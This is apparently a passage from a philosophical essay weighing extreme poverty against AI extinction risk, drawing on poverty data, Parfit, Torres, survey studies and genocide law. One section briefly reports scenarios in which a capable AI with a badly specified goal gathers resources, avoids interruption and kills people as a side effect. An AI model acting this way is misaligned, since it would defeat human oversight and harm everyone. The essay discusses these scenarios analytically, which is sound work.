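# Extreme Poverty and AI Extinction Risk: Whether They Are Comparable as Moral Priorities

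## What is being compared, and what a false equivalence is

Charities, governments and philosophers weigh extreme poverty and human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI), among other problems, when they decide where money and effort should go. Extreme poverty means living below the World Bank's international poverty line, which the Bank adjusts for prices in each country. Extinction means the death of every human being, with no successors that carry on what humans value. Some people put both on one list of global priorities, while others think this is a mistake because killing everyone is different in kind from leaving many people to suffer.

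The best-known attempt to place AI on such a list is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence released in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. Its signatories declared that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as ...". They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Bill Gates and the philosopher Peter Singer, who have both spent decades on global poverty, also signed.

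The sentence does not mention poverty. The words "such as" leave the list open, so signing did not mean denying poverty a place on it, and "alongside" is vague enough that a signatory need not think AI and pandemics matter equally. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) made a firmer claim. Its headline put extinction risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", and Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, called for the same level of effort that the world had put into the nuclear danger. Would it be a mistake to add extreme poverty to the list and give it about the same priority?

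### The argument in four steps

Someone who thinks so might argue like this:

1. Advanced AI might kill everyone.
2. Killing everyone differs in kind from widespread suffering, as genocide differs from lesser mass harms.
3. So the risk of extinction from AI and extreme poverty are not comparable.
4. So to rank them as similar priorities is a false equivalence.

Here, two harms differ in kind if no amount of the lesser harm could be as bad as the greater one. If extinction differs in kind from poverty, then extinction would be worse than poverty even if there were a thousand times as many poor people.

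The argument applies to more than poverty, because an ordinary pandemic leaves most people alive and a nuclear war might too. Anyone who accepts the four steps should therefore object to the Statement as it stands, unless the signatories meant only pandemics and wars that could kill everyone, a limit the Statement does not include.

The comparison with genocide is meant to make the difference in kind feel obvious. But *Zero sum expectations as an explanation of omnicide*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, reports its author's impression that many people find any risk of a genocide unacceptable yet object only mildly, if at all, to the idea of humanity going extinct. This is not survey evidence, but if the impression is right, horror at genocide does not automatically extend to extinction, and a defender of the argument has to explain why it should.

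Part of the explanation may be that "worse" can refer to how bad an outcome is or how wrong an act is, and wrongness also depends on intention, consent and responsibility. If an earthquake and a bombing would kill the same people, their outcomes are about equally bad, but only the bombing is wrong. Genocide is an intentional crime, while extinction from AI and most of the world's poverty could come about without anyone intending them. A fair comparison applies the same kind of judgement to both sides. Comparing the wrongness of genocide with the badness of poverty will always produce a difference in kind, but we can't infer anything about extinction from it.

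### Extreme poverty in 2026

The poverty line is currently $3.00 per person per day at 2021 purchasing power parity, meaning what three dollars would have bought in the United States in 2021. This is a very low bar, and people living on less tend to go without basic needs such as food and shelter (Mahler 2026, *Extreme Poverty*).

According to the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026), 811 million people live below the line, or about one person in ten. The figure for 2026 is a "nowcast", an estimate of the present that statisticians project from older surveys. The United Nations' *No poverty* gives 826 million for the same year and line, a difference of under 2 per cent, which is too small to affect any argument about priorities. News reports in October 2026 also gave a much larger number, 1.2 billion. This comes from a different index, which the UN Development Programme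 and an Oxford research centre compile from deprivations in housing, sanitation, electricity, cooking fuel, food and education. According to The Korea Times' *Global poverty index rises for first time since its 2010 creation* (2026), the total rose by 51.5 million in a year, but the compilers had new data for only 13 of 108 countries, and population growth explains much of the rise.

Extreme poverty has shrunk before. The World Bank's overview *Poverty* puts the number of people in extreme poverty in 1990 at around 2.3 billion. Growth in East and South Asia accounted for most of the decline that followed. Progress then stopped, and the share of people in extreme poverty is the same as in 2019. The World Bank calculates that 243 million fewer people would be poor today if the pace of 2000 to 2013 had continued. If growth continues at the rates of the past decade, more people will be in extreme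 poverty in 2030 than now.

Deaths from extreme poverty are harder to count, and the usual stand-in is child mortality. *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026), a release from the World Health Organization and its partners, gives a UN estimate that 4.9 million children died before their fifth birthday in 2024, or about 13,400 a day. Proven, low-cost measures could have prevented most of these deaths, but poverty did not cause all of them. About 2.3 million of the children were newborns, and complications of preterm birth, which also kill babies in rich countries, accounted for 36 per cent of newborn deaths. Regional differences in the causes of death give a rough idea of what poverty adds. Infectious diseases caused 54 per cent of under-five deaths in sub-Saharan Africa, against 9 per cent in Europe and Northern America. Severe malnutrition directly killed more than 100,000 children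 and weakened many others who then died of other causes.

So the figure of 4.9 million overstates how many young children poverty killed. It also excludes older children and adults, whose deaths would add to the full toll. Most people in extreme poverty will survive the year, and a death count misses the hunger, illness and lost schooling that make up much of the harm to them.

### Extinction, and the wider idea of existential risk

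*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes several ways AI could kill everyone, none of which involves a machine that hates people. A very capable system with a badly specified goal might gather resources and avoid interruption because both help it reach the goal. People might use a very capable system to do harm, or competing companies and states might deploy systems that nobody can control. To cause extinction, the damage would then have to spread, continue despite every attempt to stop it, and leave no survivors.

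That last condition is hard to meet because humans are scattered across very different places. The paper treats each step in the chain as a claim that needs its own evidence. Evidence that AI could cause a terrible disaster doesn't show that it could kill everyone. Sienicki and Sienicki offer no probability and warn against treating these possibilities as established forecasts.

They also distinguish extinction from two other outcomes. In one, civilisation collapses permanently but some people survive. In the other, people survive, perhaps in comfort, but permanently lose any real influence over where civilisation goes. All three are existential risks, meaning risks of extinction or of another permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours uses the term in this wide sense in *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, where it includes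 getting locked into a worse future.

The distinction between extinction and existential catastrophe matters for the four-step argument, which is about killing everyone. If humanity lived on in comfort but without power, it would not be extinct, and the analogy with genocide would hardly apply. The probability of an existential catastrophe is also at least as high as the probability of extinction, because extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe. Someone who cites an estimate of existential risk to support a claim about extinction therefore overstates the probability of extinction, possibly by a lot.

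### Four meanings of "not comparable"

Whether things that differ in kind are therefore "not comparable" depends on what "not comparable" means, and the phrase has no settled usage. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, writes that philosophers have used even the technical word "incommensurable" for a "jumble of loosely related ideas". Four meanings matter here.

People who call this comparison a false equivalence sometimes mean only that poverty and extinction are different kinds of things. Poverty is a condition that millions of people are in now, while extinction is an event that would happen once, if at all. This difference is real, but it doesn't settle whether the two can be compared, because people compare unlike things all the time. Health economists measure treatments in quality-adjusted life years, a unit that combines how severe an illness is with how long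 the benefit of treating it lasts. 80,000 Hours describes how this puts tuberculosis medicine and cataract surgery on one scale, though the conditions they treat have little in common.

"Not comparable" can also mean very unequal in size. About 8.3 billion people are alive, and at the 2024 rate, under-five deaths would take roughly 1,700 years to add up to that number. Even a ratio this large is a comparison, and it does not settle which problem should come first. A donor or a government also has to ask how likely the larger harm is and how much anyone can do about it. 80,000 Hours concluded that the two problems are not equal priorities by comparing them. Its founders began with global poverty in 2009, and the organisation now ranks risks from advanced AI at the top.

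A much stronger claim is that extinction has lexical priority over poverty. In a lexical ranking, any amount of one harm outweighs every amount of another, much as a dictionary puts every word beginning with "a" before every word beginning with "b", whatever letters follow. This reading best fits "difference in kind", and it does imply that extinction comes first. The problem arises when the ranking covers risks. Each policy leaves some chance of extinction, r, and some number of people in extreme poverty, p. The policy with the lower r always ranks higher, and p counts only when the two values of r are exactly equal. In an invented example, a policy that left 811 million people in extreme poverty and the chance of extinction at 4.999999 per cent would rank above one that ended extreme poverty and left the chance at 5 per cent. Exact ties are rare, so poverty would almost never affect the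 ranking.

A defender can reasonably reply that the priority applies to extinction itself, not to small changes in its probability. But the argument's first line ("might kill everyone") already describes a risk, so the defender then needs a separate rule for weighing probabilities, which the four steps do not include.

In the strict sense, two things are incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equal either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* recounts the standard example, from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinetist. Neither career seems better. But they don't seem exactly equal, because if they were, a slightly improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one, and it isn't.

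The same test works for poverty and extinction risk. Suppose that neither was the higher priority last year, and that another million people fell into extreme poverty this year. If the two problems were exactly equal in importance last year, poverty must now be the higher priority. If that seems wrong, they were not equal, and one possible explanation is that they are incommensurable.

This reading defeats the four-step argument. It supports the claim that the two are not equal, but it also rules out the claim that extinction is the higher priority, because incommensurable things cannot be ranked. Someone who says "you cannot compare them, extinction is far worse" contradicts themselves, since calling extinction worse is a comparison. A finance minister with one budget would also learn nothing from this reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers regard incomparability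 as a threat to rational choice because choosing well seems to require knowing which option is best.

Chang's *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* distinguishes incomparability from parity, a relation in which two things are comparable although neither is better and they are not exactly equal. Like incomparability, parity gives extinction no priority. If anything, it favours the view that the two problems are similar priorities, since problems on a par are roughly similar in importance, which is close to what most people mean by "similar priorities".

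### False equivalence and its neighbours

A false equivalence is the error of treating two things as equal because they share a feature, when they differ in what matters to the question. Suppose one shop worker takes home a pen and another empties the till, and the owner sacks both because both stole. The owner was deciding how severely to punish them, so the amount each stole matters. If the owner had only wanted to know whether each had taken something that wasn't theirs, treating the two alike would have been correct.

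Anyone who alleges a false equivalence has to say what question the comparison is meant to answer and what difference between the two things matters to it. This requires comparing them. For example, someone who objects to equating the theft of a pen with the theft of money from a till has already compared the two and judged that the till held more. This is a problem for an argument whose third step says that comparison is impossible.

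Giving two problems similar priority doesn't mean judging them equally bad. A hospital may spend as much on broken wrists as on a rare, fatal disease because it can mend nearly every wrist but can do little about the disease, even though its managers know the disease is worse. Similarly, someone could think extinction is vastly worse than extreme poverty and still give the two similar funding because they believe that extinction from AI is unlikely or that money does little to prevent it. They may be wrong about the facts, but they aren't drawing a false equivalence.

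False equivalence often occurs alongside a false dilemma, which presents two options as the only ones when there are more. "Either we feed the poor or we worry about AI" is a false dilemma when "we" means a whole society, which can do both. Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, made a similar point about competing dangers from AI when he said that governments and industry should confront the threat to human existence while also grappling with misuse and misinformation. The dilemma becomes more real for smaller groups and individuals. A donor can't give the same hundred dollars to both causes, and hardly anyone has a career in both.

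The other error is to dismiss a problem because a worse one exists. A broken arm still needs setting even though other patients have cancer. Similarly, the fact that extinction would be worse than poverty does not show that poverty can wait. The four steps avoid this error because their conclusion is only about ranking, but a listener could easily take them as a call to neglect the lower-ranked problem.

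### The charge from the other side

Critics of AI risk also call the equivalence false, but because they think it gives extinction too much weight. They argue that children are dying now, while deaths from rogue AI may never come, and that listing the two side by side treats a conjecture like a count of actual deaths.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) came close to this in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published the day the Statement appeared. They argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important, and questioned whether extinction from AI was as pressing as the pandemic still under way or nuclear war, which Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made an imminent threat. They also challenged the signatories, saying that company heads who believed existing systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone should shut down their data centres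 at once. They concluded that most signatories must think the danger is some way off. In Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a group of AI researchers added the worry that a focus on extinction may distract from more pressing harms.

Neither text is about poverty. Lazar and colleagues wanted to put other harms from AI first, such as rising inequality and the loss of freedom under governments that misuse it. Their reasoning also applies to poverty, because a child's death from malaria is about as urgent as a harm can be. The challenge to the signatories is weaker than it looks, because a company head may think the danger is close and keep going anyway, believing that a less careful rival would otherwise take over. And a claim made in May 2023 about how far off a technology is needs to be rechecked every year.

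The usual answer to the critics is to compare expected deaths, the number of people who would die multiplied by the probability that they do. By this measure, a small chance of everyone dying can outweigh a large and certain number of deaths. The critics reply that nobody knows the probability, so any expected number of deaths calculated from it is also a guess.

The two sides disagree about whether ranking the problems together makes extinction look too small or too big. If both are talking about which problem should get the next unit of effort, at most one is right. But they may be answering different questions. Someone can believe both that extinction could be by far the worse outcome if it happened and that extreme poverty is the harm people can already see and count.

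## Two catastrophes with equal death tolls, one of which ends humanity

The four-step argument depends on its claim that killing everyone differs in kind from other mass harms. This is hard to judge directly, because a catastrophe that kills everyone also kills more people than one that leaves survivors. Extinction may seem different in kind only because its death toll is so high. Philosophers have tried to separate the end of humanity from the number of deaths, and they disagree about whether extinction is bad beyond the deaths it causes.

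### Parfit's three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100 per cent. Each outcome is worse than the one before, and he asked which gap is bigger. He thought most people would choose the gap between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent, but he believed the gap between the two wars was "very much greater".

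Parfit thought that killing the last 1 per cent of humanity would be a greater loss than killing the first 99 per cent, because survivors of a terrible war might continue human history and extinction would end it. He would be wrong if only deaths mattered. In today's world of 8.3 billion people, the war would kill about 8.2 billion, and killing the survivors would add another 83 million. But Parfit also counted the future that would be lost. He wrote that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and that civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If all of that possible history were a single day, what has happened so far would fill a fraction of a second.

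Parfit expected two different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who want the world to contain as much happiness as possible, would regret the loss of all the happiness that future people would have had. Others see little value in a mere sum of happiness and care about the sciences, the arts and moral progress, which the philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "ideal goods". They would regret that extinction had prevented the highest achievements, which were still to come. Parfit had particular hopes for non-religious ethics, which he thought had barely started.

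Coghlan, in *What's The Worst That Could Happen?*, finds this emphasis on ethics parochial and thinks the case is stronger if it covers the whole range of human achievement, from literature to medicine. He also describes a challenge from the utilitarian R. M. Hare, who held that such things are mere ideals, good only because someone prefers them. If Hare was right, the end of music through extinction would not be bad in itself, because nobody would be left to want music.

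Parfit's claim is about how much worse extinction would be. Earlier in the book, he discusses Cardinal Newman's view that no amount of pain could be as bad as the least amount of sin. That is a difference in kind, which the four-step argument needs. Parfit calls such a view coherent but doesn't apply it to extinction. His utilitarians couldn't, because they measure both wars on a single scale of happiness. People who value ideal goods have more room to claim a difference in kind, though they would have to say that no amount of suffering could be as bad as the loss of future science and art.

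The three outcomes are also a flawed test of what extinction adds. The two wars differ by 83 million deaths as well as in whether humanity survives, so a reader who finds the total war much worse may be reacting to either difference. A reader who doubts that one person in a hundred, scattered across a ruined planet, could rebuild anything will see little difference between the wars, even if they care a great deal about humanity's future.

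### Torres's two worlds

The philosopher Émile P. Torres has a thought experiment in which two worlds suffer the same number of deaths. World A contains 11 billion people and World B contains 10 billion. An identical catastrophe kills 10 billion people in each, leaving a billion survivors in World A and humanity extinct in World B. Torres asks whether the catastrophe in World B is worse, and whether a person who caused both would have done something extra wrong in World B.

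Anyone who answers yes must be relying on the fact that one catastrophe ended humanity and the other didn't, since the number of deaths and the way people died are the same in both worlds.

World A has a billion survivors who will grieve, and if you count only suffering, their grief makes World A slightly worse. But people in World B might die knowing that nobody will come after them. Torres has argued that this knowledge could cause a despair that ordinary disasters don't, because people could no longer comfort each other by saying that it isn't the end of the world. For the test to work, we have to set the survivors' grief aside and suppose that the victims in both worlds die without knowing whether anyone will survive.

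Torres calls the two main answers the equivalence view and the further-loss view. On the equivalence view, extinction is bad or wrong only because of how people die or suffer in the process, so the two catastrophes are equally bad. On the further-loss view, extinction is also bad because of what is lost afterwards, such as future lives and achievements, so the catastrophe that ends humanity is worse.

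### Counting only the harm of dying out

One argument for the equivalence view starts from the person-affecting view, which holds that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. The 10 billion victims in World B lose just as much as the victims in World A. The children whom survivors might have had will never exist, so World B's emptiness makes nobody's life worse. The philosopher Jan Narveson defended a utilitarianism of this type in the 1960s, arguing that we should make people happy but have no duty to create more happy people.

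If an AI system killed everyone in 2050, a person-affecting philosopher would count every death in full, including those of children born between now and then, but would not count the children the victims would otherwise have had.

On the person-affecting view, however, coming into existence can't benefit anyone, so presumably it can't harm anyone either. Yet it seems clearly wrong to have a child who is certain to live in agony. Someone who holds the view needs to explain why misery counts against creating a life when happiness doesn't count in favour of it.

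Contractualism, a theory associated with T. M. Scanlon, offers another approach. It holds, roughly, that an act is wrong if every principle allowing it could reasonably be rejected by someone objecting on their own behalf. In 2017 Elizabeth Finneron-Burns applied this to extinction. She considered four reasons extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them. Only the last two give any individual a complaint, so a contractualist has to leave out the others. She concluded that extinction would not be wrong if it imposed no involuntary harm on people who exist.

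This assumes, as both Finneron-Burns and Scanlon do, that nobody can have an interest in coming into existence. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020) challenge that premise in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, and it is open to doubt. Parfit thought you could defend either the claim that a person benefits from being given a life worth living or its denial.

On the equivalence view, extinction is bad only because of the deaths and suffering it involves, which count the same way as those in a war or famine. The view therefore implies that killing 9 billion people in a world of 11 billion would be worse than killing all 8.3 billion people alive today, even though the larger killing would leave 2 billion survivors.

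But killing everyone would still be the largest mass killing possible. It would kill about ten times as many people as now live in extreme poverty. Torres, who accepts the equivalence view with some qualifications, thinks this is reason enough to work hard at preventing such catastrophes. So someone can reject the second step of the four-step argument and still think that extinction would be far worse than extreme poverty.

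For a contractualist, the gap may be even narrower. Scanlon compares people's complaints one at a time and doesn't add them together. A child dying of malaria has as strong a complaint as a child killed by an AI system, because each loses a whole life. Scanlon does count people when their complaints are equally strong, so if we could prevent only one of two catastrophes and every victim had the same amount to lose, we should prevent the one that would kill more people.

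The equivalence view looks weakest when humanity ends without anyone dying early. If everyone on Earth freely decided not to have children and the last people died peacefully in old age, an equivalence theorist would have to say that nothing bad had happened. Sidgwick, by contrast, thought that a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest conceivable crime.

An equivalence theorist can ask who the victim of this crime would be. Everyone got what they wanted, and preventing it would have required some of them to have children they didn't want. The example may also seem sadder than it should because we picture the last few thousand people growing old with no doctors or nurses, or doubt that 8 billion people could have agreed. Even with these thoughts set aside, many people will still feel that something of great value has been lost. The equivalence theorist has to call this feeling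 a mistake, which is a real weakness of the view.

It doesn't help the four-step argument much. If a voluntary ending would be a loss, then extinction is bad in some way beyond the harm of dying out, but we don't yet know how bad. AI killing everyone would also be very different from a voluntary ending. Even if it were instant and painless, most equivalence theorists could condemn it, because an early death takes away the rest of a person's life. Only someone who agreed with Epicurus that death doesn't harm the person who dies would have trouble explaining why it was bad.

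### Counting what comes after

Further-loss theorists agree that all these deaths would be terrible, but they disagree with each other about what else would be lost.

The most familiar argument that extinction is worse is that it also prevents future people from existing. In 2013 the philosopher Nick Bostrom conservatively estimated humanity's potential at 10^16 or more lives of normal length. If a life that never happens is as great a loss as a life cut short, the deaths of all 8.3 billion people alive today would make up less than a millionth of the total loss from extinction. Peter Singer, Nick Beckstead and Matthew Wage wrote in the same year that billions of painful deaths would be very bad, but that the absence of future generations would be by far the worst thing about extinction.

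This makes extinction about a million times as bad as the deaths alone, but that is still a difference in amount. Writers on this subject sometimes call it a difference in kind, meaning that extinction is the only event certain to destroy everything of value in the future, but the four-step argument needs more than this. On a scale that adds up lives and happiness, some amount of poverty, over a long enough period, would always be as bad as extinction. Only an infinite future would change that, and a billion years with a finite population isn't infinite. If ending poverty sooner made the next thousand years go a little better, that would count on the same scale too.

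The size of the loss also depends on what the future would have been like. If most future lives were going to be miserable, their absence would be a good thing. Some philosophers, such as David Benatar, think it would be better if humanity ceased to exist, though Benatar rejects killing people to bring this about.

The comparison also depends on who counts as "humanity". Finneron-Burns points out in *‘Humanity’* that philosophers use the word in many ways without clear agreement on its meaning. This matters a great deal when AI is the cause, because if we want a future full of happy lives, machines with happy lives of their own might supply it after killing us. Everyone alive would still have died, but the further loss would be smaller or might even disappear. Someone who finds this no consolation probably cares about something other than the number of happy lives.

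The main objection to counting future lives is that it puts people who don't exist above people who are dying now. If an unlived life is as great a loss as a life cut short, then a couple's decision not to conceive a child is about as great a loss as a child's death from malaria, which hardly anyone believes.

One reply is to give unlived lives less weight, but a moderate discount changes very little with numbers like Bostrom's. If each unlived life counts for a thousandth of a life cut short, the lost future still outweighs the deaths of everyone alive by more than a thousand to one. The deaths would be the larger part of the loss only if the weight were below about one in a million, which is close to not counting unlived lives at all.

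A better reply distinguishes badness from wrongness. Someone can think that the empty future would be the worst part of extinction and also that a sick child has a claim on our help that a merely possible child doesn't. This reply requires a separate account of what we owe to people who already exist.

Samuel Scheffler identifies a loss that doesn't depend on counting the people who would never be born. He asks you to imagine that you will live to a normal old age but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after your death. The news would probably horrify you, even though it wouldn't shorten your life. It might also make much of what you do seem pointless, such as searching for a cancer cure that is still decades away. Scheffler concludes that many of the things we value now depend on other people living after us. He adds that part of valuing something is wanting it to last, so anyone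 who values singing or friendship already has a reason to want humanity to continue.

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) presents an economic model in which a person faces a chance m of dying in each period and humanity faces a chance M of extinction. A purely selfish person gives consumption t periods from now a weight of (1 − m)^t × (1 − M)^t, because either event would end that person's life. For someone who cares equally about every generation of a family whose births replace its deaths, m drops out because children carry on after their parents die. Extinction would leave nobody to carry on, so the weight is (1 − M)^t. Suppose m is 2 per cent a year and M is 0.1 per cent. Over fifty years, the selfish person's weight falls to about 35 per cent, while the other person's falls only to about 95 per cent.

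The loss Scheffler describes is again a limited amount, because it falls on people who are alive and can't exceed what they have to lose. This protects him from the charge of putting the unborn first. But much of the loss requires a warning. If extinction came suddenly, nobody would have time to find their work pointless, and in the clean version of the two worlds nobody knows that humanity is ending. An equivalence theorist can also accept the despair as one more harm of dying out, but can't accept Scheffler's further thought that it would be bad for the things we value to end even if nobody were there to mind.

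Johann Frick's answer, also from 2017, is that humanity is valuable for its own sake, much as people often say of a language or a species. He agrees with Finneron-Burns that people who never exist have no complaint. He thinks World B is worse because humanity itself is gone. On his view, we should respond to humanity's value by keeping it going, which doesn't require making the population as large as possible.

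This is the most promising version for someone who wants a difference in kind. The value of humanity isn't a sum of individual lives, so you can't reach it by adding more people in poverty. But a separate kind of value can still be outweighed. A painting's value isn't a sum of lives either, and most of us would let it burn to save a child. The defender therefore has to add that nothing could outweigh the survival of humanity. *Why prevent human extinction?* (2024) presents an argument that views which give humanity an additional value of this type inevitably run into conflicts. For example, if humanity could survive only with every future person living in torment, and survival outweighed everything else, we would have to choose the torment. Frick's idea is much easier to accept if the value of humanity has limits, but then it doesn't support the four-step argument.

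### How ordinary people judge extinction

A defender of the argument might say that none of this theory is necessary because anyone can see that extinction is uniquely bad. Psychologists have tested whether people see it that way.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78 per cent said yes. They then ran a version of Parfit's thought experiment with larger samples. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in the expected order then said whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The researchers counted those who chose the second and third as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

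The study used 80 per cent instead of Parfit's 99 to make recovery more plausible. Going from no catastrophe to 80 per cent dead also kills only four times as many people as going from 80 to 100, whereas in Parfit's version the ratio is 99 to one. Both effects should make it easier to agree with Parfit.

Some participants got different versions of the question. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them. A third version included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, and a fourth added that if humanity survived, it would have a very long future, better than today in every conceivable way. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

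| Version of the question | UK public (1,251 people) | US public (855) | Oxford students (196) | People devoted to reducing existential risk (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

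Parfit was right about most people. Asked the plain question, only about one in five members of the public agreed with him. The zebra and sterilisation results suggest part of the reason, which is that people think mainly of the victims, and the more vivid the human deaths are, the less attention the end of the species gets. (In the US sample, the effect of sterilisation was small enough that it could have been chance.)

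Schubert and colleagues think people also overlook the long term, and that with more reflection they might move towards Parfit's answer. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. But a reminder to think about the long-term future also gives participants a hint about which answer the researchers have in mind, and even with the reminder, no more than about half of the public chose it. The share rose much more when participants were told that the future would be wonderful. This fits the idea that extinction is bad because of the good things it prevents, but fits badly with the idea that it is uniquely bad whatever the future holds.

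The samples give reason for caution about both figures. The 37 per cent excludes about a third of the Oxford students who got the plain question, because they didn't rank the outcomes as expected. The 86 per cent comes from only 28 people, whom the researchers recruited because they already considered existential risk the most important cause.

There is some evidence that people value the survival of humanity in the way Frick describes. *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, found that people preferred a longer human history with fewer people alive at a time (for example, a million people for 300,000 years) to a shorter one with more people alive at a time. The researchers take this as a sign that people want humanity to last for reasons beyond the welfare of future individuals.

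In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare extinction with poverty, which none of these experiments did. They had 251 Americans rank eight social issues from most important (1) to least important (8). Healthcare came first with an average rank of 2.6, and reducing poverty came second with 2.8. Education, homelessness, and law and order followed. Reducing the risk of extinction in the next hundred years came sixth, at 5.3, ahead of only transport and car crashes.

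This ranking is the closest thing to a popular vote on the question, but it compares the two priorities only roughly. The poverty item was "reducing poverty", and many Americans will have thought of poverty in the United States, not of people living on less than $3 a day. The extinction item covered every cause, not only AI. Participants also disagreed more about extinction than about any other issue on the list, so many ranked it much higher or lower than its average of sixth.

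The answers also depend on the question. When Coleman and colleagues asked 185 Americans about extinction on its own, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. In two later experiments, they asked people to divide limited resources between extinction risk and five other issues, which did not include poverty. The control group leaned slightly towards prioritising extinction risk in one experiment and slightly against it in the other.

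People seem to rank extinction low even though they think it is possible. The median American put the chance of extinction within a hundred years at 5 per cent, and in a sample of 143 people in China the median for this century was 15 per cent. When asked how likely extinction would have to be to become the very highest priority, the median respondent said 30 per cent in the United States and 40 per cent in China.

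They then tried to change people's minds. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a risk to a city of a million people, which made the stakes of extinction easier to grasp. The median probability these participants required fell from 20 per cent to 9.5 per cent, but they gave extinction no more priority over the other issues than the control group did. In another experiment, with 568 people, some received 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying the probability of a disaster by its size. The training didn't raise the priority they gave to extinction either, but it lowered their median estimate of its likelihood from 12 per cent to 5 per cent.

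Many people find probabilities difficult, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But the typical answer was roughly one in three, and someone who thought that extinction outranked every other problem, however small the risk, should have said that even a tiny probability was enough.

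## The law of genocide and the loss of a whole people

None of these surveys asked about genocide, yet the second step of the four-step argument uses it as the model for a difference in kind. Most people agree that genocide is in a class of its own, but it is harder to say why, since famines and ordinary wars can kill just as many people. If we can find out what sets genocide apart, we can check whether extinction from AI has it too.

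### What counts as genocide in law

The Polish lawyer Raphael Lemkin coined the word "genocide" during the Second World War by joining the Greek *genos*, a race or tribe, to the Latin *-cide*, killing. He defined it as the destruction of a nation or an ethnic group (Lemkin, *Axis Rule in Occupied Europe*, 1944). Lemkin had escaped to America, but the Nazis gassed 49 members of his family at Treblinka, including his parents (*The Unsung Hero Who Coined the Term "Genocide"*, The New Republic).

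Four years after his book, the United Nations' *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (1948) made the word the name of a crime. It lists five acts: killing members of a group, causing them serious bodily or mental harm, imposing living conditions meant to destroy the group physically, preventing births within it, and forcibly transferring its children to another group. Any of these is genocide if the perpetrators intend to destroy all or part of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "as such".

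Genocide can occur without anyone dying. A state that took away all of a minority's children in order to destroy the group would be guilty even if every child lived to old age. Conspiracy, incitement and attempt are also crimes under the Genocide Convention, so someone can be guilty before any of the intended victims are harmed.

Kirgis (2005) explains in *UN Commission's Report on Violations of International Humanitarian Law in Darfur* that mass killing without the specific intent to destroy a group does not amount to genocide, so even killing millions of people may not qualify. The group must also be one of the four kinds listed in the Genocide Convention. An earlier draft included political groups, but the final text leaves them out, so a government that killed every communist in the country because they were communists would be guilty of other crimes but not of genocide.

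Scholars disagree about what killers have to intend for their actions to count as genocide. Stalin's grain policy starved millions of people in the 1930s, and some scholars deny that it was genocide, because he wanted grain to trade for industrial materials and the deaths were a side effect. The genocide scholar Israel Charny replies that Stalin foresaw the deaths and that this should be enough. This dispute matters for AI because an AI system that took over the world's farmland for some other purpose would also kill people as a side effect.

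On either reading, whether an act is genocide depends on the perpetrators' state of mind. The loss of a people matters mainly as the outcome they were trying to bring about. Genocide and the loss of a people can each occur without the other.

### What is lost with a people

Lemkin thought that the rest of the world also loses when a nation is destroyed, because world culture consists of what different peoples contribute to it, and that nation's future contributions are lost. In 1946 he asked readers to imagine how much poorer culture would be if the Poles had never had the chance to produce Copernicus, Chopin and Curie.

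International judges later reasoned in a similar way. In an appeal ruling on the massacre at Srebrenica, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that people who commit genocide seek to deprive humanity of the "manifold richness" of its nationalities, races, ethnicities and religions, and called this a crime against all humankind. The United Nations' *Report of the International Commission of Inquiry on Darfur to the Secretary-General* (2005) quotes the ruling.

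It is uncomfortable to measure the loss of a people by what it gave to other cultures, such as Chopin's music. By that measure, losing a small people whose songs nobody else has heard would seem a small loss. Its members might reasonably object that the worth of their lives together did not depend on contributing to anyone else's culture.

In *Genocide and Social Death*, the philosopher Claudia Card (2003) argues that genocide differs from other mass murder because it attacks the victims' "social vitality", the relationships among the living and between generations that give people an identity and their lives a meaning. People who lose all of this suffer social death, a term she takes from the sociologist Orlando Patterson's work on slavery. Social death can happen to people who survive. Some Holocaust survivors, for example, lost their families, their villages and a way of life they could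 never resume. Social death can also make dying worse by removing the rituals and company that make death bearable.

Card says that genocide, like other crimes, harms individuals, and that it harms them because they belong to a group. This makes her account easier to accept for people who doubt that a group can be harmed apart from its members.

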